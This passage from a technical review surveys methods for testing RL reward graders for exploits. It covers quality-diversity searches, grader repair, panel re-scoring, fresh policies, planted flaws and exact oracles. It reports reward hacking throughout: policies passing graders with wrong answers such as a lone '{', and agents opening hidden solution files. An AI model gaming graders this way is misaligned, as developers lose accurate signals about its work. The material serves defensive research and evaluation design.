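Trying every cell takes only 25 evaluations, so 45 are more than enough. Mouret and Clune noted that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a user can step directly from cell to cell, and here the program can do that by choosing the kind and intensity of each edit. The poor result for single-objective search supports looking for variety, but the developer could get it from a checklist.

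The method is more useful when nobody knows in advance how to produce a candidate for a given cell. *EliteReplay* (2026) reports a larger search, for varied correct solutions to 1,000 questions. Eight rounds of mutation raised the number of occupied cells from 1,132 to 2,708. The researchers also gave MAP-Elites and ordinary sampling 72,000 attempts each. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with MAP-Elites and 45.5% with ordinary sampling. These were honest solutions, so the result supports the search method but does not show that it would find more exploits.

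### Repairing the grader

Shihab and Afrin then retrained the Qwen grader on the exploits and ran a new search against it. The number of exploits fell from 44 to one on GSM8K and from 41 to zero on MATH-500. In a separate check, the retrained grader still ranked all the correct solutions above corrupted versions.

A stricter experiment gave a less favorable result. The researchers found 20 exploits on half of the problems and trained the grader to score each one clearly below the correct solution. They ran the same attacks on the other half before and after this training, which they repeated with three random seeds.

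| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit, out of 54 | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Average gain | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |

Exploits became rarer, but the worst one kept more than half of its original gain. The grader also became better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones. However, it scored both kinds of solution higher than before, which made its scores less accurate as probabilities. This does no harm if a developer only uses the scores to compare solutions, but a grader with a fixed pass mark could accept more wrong answers.

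The archive did not improve the repair. Training on exploits from random edits, from trying every cell, or from a search for only the strongest attacks left two of 54 problems with an exploit, which was at least as good as the result with MAP-Elites. Training on clean solutions alone changed nothing. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement comes from training on exploits, and claim only that the archive provides an organized record of what they tested.

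However, the experiment was a weak test of whether diversity helps. All 20 exploits in the MAP-Elites training set added checking steps, so they varied little in strategy. The researchers had planned to leave out one kind of edit during the repair and see whether the grader also improved on it, but every exploit available for training was of that kind. Whether a repair against one strategy protects against others remains unknown.

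### An audit that returned only zeros

Shihab and Afrin also tried to test a third grader, Skywork-o1. The search found no exploits under either rule and no exploit cells, and the largest gain was exactly 0.000. Exploits from the other two graders also appeared to fail against it. Skywork-o1 looked like the most robust of the three by every measure in the study.

The program could not read this grader's scores and returned zero for every step. Every solution, right or wrong, scored the same, so no edit could raise the score. The researchers excluded the results and reported the failure, much as Ray did when jsonschema could not parse its test inputs.

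The developer can catch this error before the search by running the grader on a few solutions with known scores and confirming that the program reproduces those scores. Running the search on a grader with a planted flaw would also test the rest of the procedure, including the edits and the independent check of the answers.

### Who chooses the descriptors

In most of these studies, the researchers designed the grid themselves, so it covers the flaws they thought of. None of the five kinds of edit in Shihab and Afrin's grid replaces a whole solution with a lone "{", the exploit that came to dominate in Huang and colleagues' work. A search could fill all 25 cells without testing it. The grid also leaves out empty answers, gibberish and fake system messages.

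Adding descriptors widens the grid, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors, as Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive...*. With five levels each, two descriptors give 25 cells, four give 625 and six give 15,625. Their version of the algorithm instead divides the space into a fixed number of regions, which keeps the archive manageable but makes each region broader.

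A large grid also needs a score that can guide the search. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) filled 36 of the 216 cells in the grid. Every strategy received the same middling score against one target, so the search had no basis for choosing which candidates to develop. A pass/fail grader causes a similar problem because every rejected answer scores zero, however close it came to passing. If the grader is a language model, the developer can use its probability of accepting an answer as the score.

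Some methods group candidates by similarity instead of using a fixed grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two measures of similarity on the same 3,139 attack prompts, with settings tuned for each. One measure compared embeddings, and the other asked a model whether two prompts implied each other. With one grouping method, embeddings produced 167 groups, and only 1.7% of the prompts in them were off-topic. The implication measure produced ten groups, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and about 81% were off-topic.

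In full searches, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became more similar on average under every method the researchers tried, and using more groups did not reliably prevent this. With automatic grouping, a developer therefore chooses a similarity measure instead of descriptors, and that choice can matter just as much. The developer still has to read examples from each group to check that the groups correspond to different strategies.

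## Tests that separate a sound grader from a narrow policy

A search for flaws tests the grader from outside the training run. The run produces far more data than any search, but those data cannot show whether the grader is sound. Each test in this section changes something the run kept the same, such as the policy, the grader or the set of known flaws.

### What the training record cannot settle

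Moya and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a training record, even one that contains every prompt, output, verdict, probability and gradient. They assume the grader only passes or fails outputs, never changes, and accepts every correct output. They also assume the record contains no other information about correctness.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every output the grader accepts is correct and one in which some accepted outputs are wrong. Both worlds have the same prompts, grader, starting policy, training algorithm and random numbers. At the first step, the policy therefore writes the same output in both worlds and receives the same verdict. It also makes the same update, because training uses only the verdict and not whether the output is correct. If the records match up to any step, the same reasoning shows that they match at the next one.

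A monitor that reads the record must raise the alarm equally often whether or not the grader has accepted errors. If it catches accepted errors 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when there are none.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not tell us which ones. If every correct accepted output were wrong and every wrong one were correct, the record would be the same, so any guess about a particular output would be right in one case and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. This includes common safeguards such as penalizing a policy for moving too far from its starting point.

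The result rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the correct answers are, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. For example, anyone who knows that a problem asks for a number can tell that a lone "{" is wrong.

Audits add the missing information by checking accepted outputs against a trusted source. Moya and colleagues tried this with a small model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits to discourage wrong outputs that the grader accepted, 97.2% of outputs were correct if every accepted output was audited, and 95.2% if a quarter were.

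The researchers had taught the policy this exploit before training, so the audits had many errors to find. Audits of a collapsed policy may find none, even if the grader is unsound.

### Re-scoring the outputs with other graders

In the simplest test, the developer re-scores the policy's outputs with graders that were not used in training and looks for outputs that only the training grader accepts.

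*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used this test on medical and science questions. The researchers trained policies against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 iterations, a panel of three frontier models checked the rubric criteria that the training grader had newly credited. A credit counted as incorrect only if all three rejected it.

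With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training to well over half. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

In *No Free Checker*, a survey of graders for robot policies, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) propose summarizing such a comparison as the policy's improvement according to the panel divided by its improvement according to the training grader. If the training grader's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the panel's rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the ratio is 0.2, so only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's scores. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training grader's rose.

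A panel can share the training grader's mistakes. In the rubric study, the panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so it could not penalize anything the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics, the same kind of judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

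Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. If independent judges each missed an exploit 20% of the time, all nine would miss it about once in two million cases, while a panel of two would miss it 4% of the time.

The rubric study also describes a warning sign that needs no panel. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training while the training reward kept rising. The signal worked on these tasks but isn't guaranteed to work on others, so the result is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues.

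These checks test the grader only on outputs that the policy wrote. If the policy has narrowed onto honest answers, every panel will agree with the training grader, so the developer also needs to re-score outputs from earlier in training. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's error rate on both the first and the last checkpoint, mainly to catch errors that become more common as the policy learns to exploit them. A fall in the error rate can be just as informative, because if the grader is unchanged, the fall must come from a change in the outputs.

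### Training fresh policies against a frozen grader

In another test, the developer freezes the grader and trains new policies against it, starting from different random seeds, model families or earlier checkpoints. An exploit that appears only in the new runs shows that the grader is flawed and that the first policy's low exploit rate was misleading.

Researchers used this test before it was applied to language models. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents learned to play video games while a reward model learned alongside them. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues showed that a reward function can work for the policy that trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. They call this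 a relearning failure. Its severity depended partly on which examples of behavior the reward function had learned from, so there is reason to worry about graders that learn from a narrow policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results. The researchers repaired flawed reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, then trained new policies with different seeds. All three repaired functions still produced near-optimal policies. But the glucose policy got worse when trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. That is sensible when using the reward function, but a developer testing it should train for longer, since the extra steps exposed the problem.

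A fresh run can also reveal flaws that a fixed test set misses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used exploits from one run to build about 15,000 new training examples for a reward model and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set. When a policy was trained against it, the reward kept rising, but the policy's scores on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. The exploits identified in this run were mostly different from those in the first.

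A fresh policy can perform poorly even when the grader is sound because, as the Atari study notes, an agent can fail to maximize a good reward. To prove that the grader is flawed, the developer has to find wrong outputs that it accepted.

A single clean run is also weak evidence that a grader is sound. If a flaw leads to exploitation in half of all runs, as in the ten-seed experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, there is about a 3% chance that none of five fresh runs will exploit it. If only a quarter of runs exploit the flaw, the developer needs 11 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

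Changing only the random seed may not be enough. The random seed affects which outputs the policy samples, but every run begins with the same propensities. If the starting model almost never produces an exploit, as with the policies that Lyu and colleagues had not seeded with exploits, more random seeds will add little. Other model families and earlier checkpoints have different propensities, and the developer can also seed a policy with known exploits.

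Training many policies takes a lot of compute. A first step that takes less is to have several models answer the prompts without training them further, and see which wrong answers the grader accepts. This check matters most where the new models' outputs are so unlike the old policy's that the bound for a change of policy gives no useful limit. It can't replace training, because some exploits become common only after the policy has been rewarded for them.

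### Asking capable models to find flaws

A developer can also ask capable models to look for flaws in the grader. This can find flaws that a training run would take a long time to reach, because it does not rely on a model trying an exploit unprompted.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to pass the tests for 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work. The models could not read the test code, but they found exploits in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. A language model judged which attempts were exploits, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. These counts are minimums, since a longer search might have found more.

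They then had a weaker model repair the graders in a loop of attacks and fixes, much like the one Zhong, Segal and colleagues describe. Before the loop, they moved each grader into a separate environment the agent could not alter. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the repairs, did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The first three columns give the share of its attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the share of honest attempts that passed.

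| Version of the graders | Attacker has no help | Attacker knows published exploits | Attacker can read the grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate environment | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repaired graders look fairly robust when the attacker has no help, with 12.1% of attacks succeeding, but nearly two-thirds succeed when the attacker can read the code. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but very misleading.

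In the repaired graders, known exploits worked less often than attacks the model devised on its own. Changing a grader can stop old exploits from working while leaving other flaws in place, so a developer who only replays old exploits will overestimate how well the repair worked.

The quality of the search for exploits also limits the repair. When the attacker in the repair loop could not read the grader's code, Opus 5 still exploited the resulting graders in 91.2% of attempts once it had the code.

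The column for honest attempts is an essential control because a grader that rejects everything cannot be exploited. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks that protected honest solutions during the repairs, the success rate of attacks with access to the code fell further, to 57.5%, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, to 71.2%.

When a search finds no exploits, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Across all the benchmarks in the study, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, three attacks in a row failed on 201 of them. If an attack still worked 30% of the time, three attempts would all fail 34% of the time, so some of those 201 tasks may still be exploitable. The attacker may also try the same few strategies repeatedly, as Tava's attackers did.

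Finding an exploit through search does not show that a policy would ever find it during training. To learn whether it would, the developer needs to measure how likely the policy is to produce the exploit.

### Planting known flaws

When a search finds no flaws in a grader, the developer needs to know whether it could have found one. The developer can check this by planting a known flaw in the grader as a positive control. If the search misses the planted flaw, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the grader is sound.

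Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted the same flaw in 89 tasks. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests, with a note describing its contents, and logged every time an agent opened one of those files. GPT-5.6-Sol opened at least one in 34.5% of tasks when it had no instructions about them. The share fell to 15.9% after a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and to zero when the researchers told the model not to open files with solutions or tests.

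The flaw was equally available in all three conditions, so the entire drop in exploitation came from the model's behavior. Someone who saw only the exploit rates could easily have attributed it to a better grader. The researchers stress that their logs detect only the planted flaw, so the true rate of exploitation may be higher.

A positive control that uses one kind of flaw gives little evidence about whether a policy would exploit other kinds. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which planted four kinds of flaw in text-based games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 read an opponent's leaked instructions in 60% of trials but opened hidden solutions in only 10%. The developer therefore needs to plant several kinds of flaw, including some that are hard to find.

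Planted flaws can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a search finds eight of ten planted flaws and 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are about 80% of the total, so about three remain. That assumption is often too optimistic, since people tend to plant flaws they already know how to look for.

A developer can test specifically for narrowing by planting a flaw in a strategy family that the policy used early in training but has since dropped, then continuing to train a copy of the policy against a copy of the grader. If the copy never finds the flaw, the original run's lack of exploits is not evidence that the grader is sound for that family. If the copy finds it quickly, the policy is still exploring that family, and the lack of exploits is better evidence that the grader is sound there. The copy may well miss the flaw, as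 happened with some of the phrases that Egashira and colleagues planted.

### Using exact oracles

For a few tasks, a program called an exact oracle can determine whether any output is correct, so the developer does not have to rely on a panel that may share the grader's mistakes.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an oracle for rules that allow or block requests, like those that control access to cloud services. Each request has ten features, giving 124,416 possible requests. The model being trained has to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it, and the oracle calculates exactly which features did. They trained models against deliberately flawed graders while the oracle scored every output separately.

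One flawed grader checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize naming irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name nearly all of them. The grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained with the oracle as their grader reached an average of 0.871.

Before training, the researchers tested the graders on explanations of known quality. This flawed grader preferred the worse of two explanations 20.8% of the time. Such tests, combined with the direction of each grader's errors and a short pilot run, predicted what kind of failure each grader would cause.

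The tests did not predict how severe the failure would be. Training on the flawed grader instead of the oracle lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs with different software, models and settings. The flaw persisted throughout, with the grader overstating the true score by 0.14 to 0.31.

A weak policy can completely hide a flaw in the grader. One model's true score started at 0.672 and fell by only 0.017, too little to distinguish from chance. After more preparation, the same model started at 0.764 and fell by 0.087. A developer who had used only the weaker version as a fresh policy could have concluded that the grader was sound.

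An oracle can only check the outputs it receives, so it does not solve the problem of a narrow policy. Exact oracles are also rare, and most graders exist because no such program is available. This one works because the rules are simple and the number of possible requests is limited.

### Crossing graders with policies

The tests so far vary either the grader or the policy. A developer who has repaired a grader during training needs to vary both, because both have changed.

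The test uses two versions of the grader, from before and after the repairs, and two policies: the collapsed policy from the end of training and a fresh policy that has not trained against either version. Both policies answer the same prompts, both graders score all the outputs, and a trusted source determines which outputs are wrong.

The table uses invented numbers based on the first section's example. The old grader has that example's false-positive rates, the collapsed policy has the late propensities, and the fresh policy has the early ones. The other rows show four possible versions of the new grader. The partial repair lowers the false-positive rate for C to 0.001, and the full repair also lowers the rates for A to 0.01 and B to 0.02. Exploits are expected counts per 10,000 outputs.

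| Grader | Exploits, collapsed policy | Exploits, fresh policy | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.6 | 235 | 95% |
| New, but no better | 5.6 | 235 | 95% |
| New, repaired only for family C | 0.7 | 211 | 95% |
| New, repaired for all families | 0.1 | 4.5 | 94% |
| New, but too strict | 0.1 | 4.5 | 60% |

A developer who watches a single training run sees about 235 exploits per 10,000 outputs at the start, with the old grader and a varied policy. At the end, with the new grader and the collapsed policy, the developer sees 5.6, 0.7 or 0.1. All three look like a huge improvement, even though the 5.6 result involved no repair.

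The row for the old grader shows the effect of narrowing, because only the policy differs. The column for the fresh policy shows the effect of the repairs. A drop from 235 to 4.5 indicates that the new grader is much better, at least for the strategies the fresh policy uses.

We might expect this partial repair from co-training with a narrow policy. When tested with the collapsed policy, the new grader lets through an eighth as many exploits as the old one. It lets through only 10% fewer from the fresh policy, because nearly all of that policy's exploits come from families A and B.

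The full repair and the grader that is too strict have the same exploit counts. Only the share of correct answers accepted distinguishes them, so this design should also include Zeng and colleagues' control for honest attempts.

If the fresh policy produces few exploits against the old grader, either that grader was already sound or the fresh policy is also narrow. Planted flaws can help distinguish these cases. If the collapsed policy produces many exploits against the new grader but the fresh policy produces few, the collapsed policy has probably settled on an exploit that the repairs missed.

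Estimating the collapsed policy's exploit rate requires a large sample. At a rate of 0.7 exploits per 10,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains no exploits about half the time. The fresh policy gives more information per output, especially if the developer reports false-positive rates separately for each family.

Scoring stored outputs may still miss exploits that appear only through training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that such static audits understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. A more thorough test would train several fresh policies against each grader and compare the share of runs in which the policy learns to exploit the grader.

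This design follows from the evidence but has not been tested in full. The closest published example, a study by Zeng and colleagues, compares three versions of each grader using three attackers and a control for honest attempts. The attackers were prompted models, and none had collapsed while training against the graders, so the results show the effect of the repairs but not of a narrowing policy.

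### What a report of robustness should state

A report of an exploit rate needs to describe the policy that produced it. For the collapsed policy in the example, a useful report might state that 101 of 10,000 outputs were wrong and that the grader accepted six of those wrong outputs. It would add that 100 of the wrong outputs came from family C, one from family A and none from family B, and that the effective number of families among them was 1.06, compared with 2.46 early in training. Readers could then see that the sample contains almost no evidence about A and none about B.

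The report should list the strategies the developer tried, including those that failed, and the number of wrong outputs tested for each. If an archive guided the search, the report should give the archive's coverage and say who chose the descriptors. It should also state how the developer decided which outputs were wrong, how many they checked, and whether the checking method could make the same mistakes as the grader. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, which would also show whether a grader has become too strict.

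For each search, readers need to know which model ran it, how many attempts it made, what it knew about the grader, and how many planted flaws it found. For fresh policies, they need to know the starting models, the number of seeds, the length of training, and the number of runs with confirmed exploits. "No exploits in 300 steps with one seed" is a much weaker result than "no exploits in 11 runs from three model families", but "no exploits found" could describe either.
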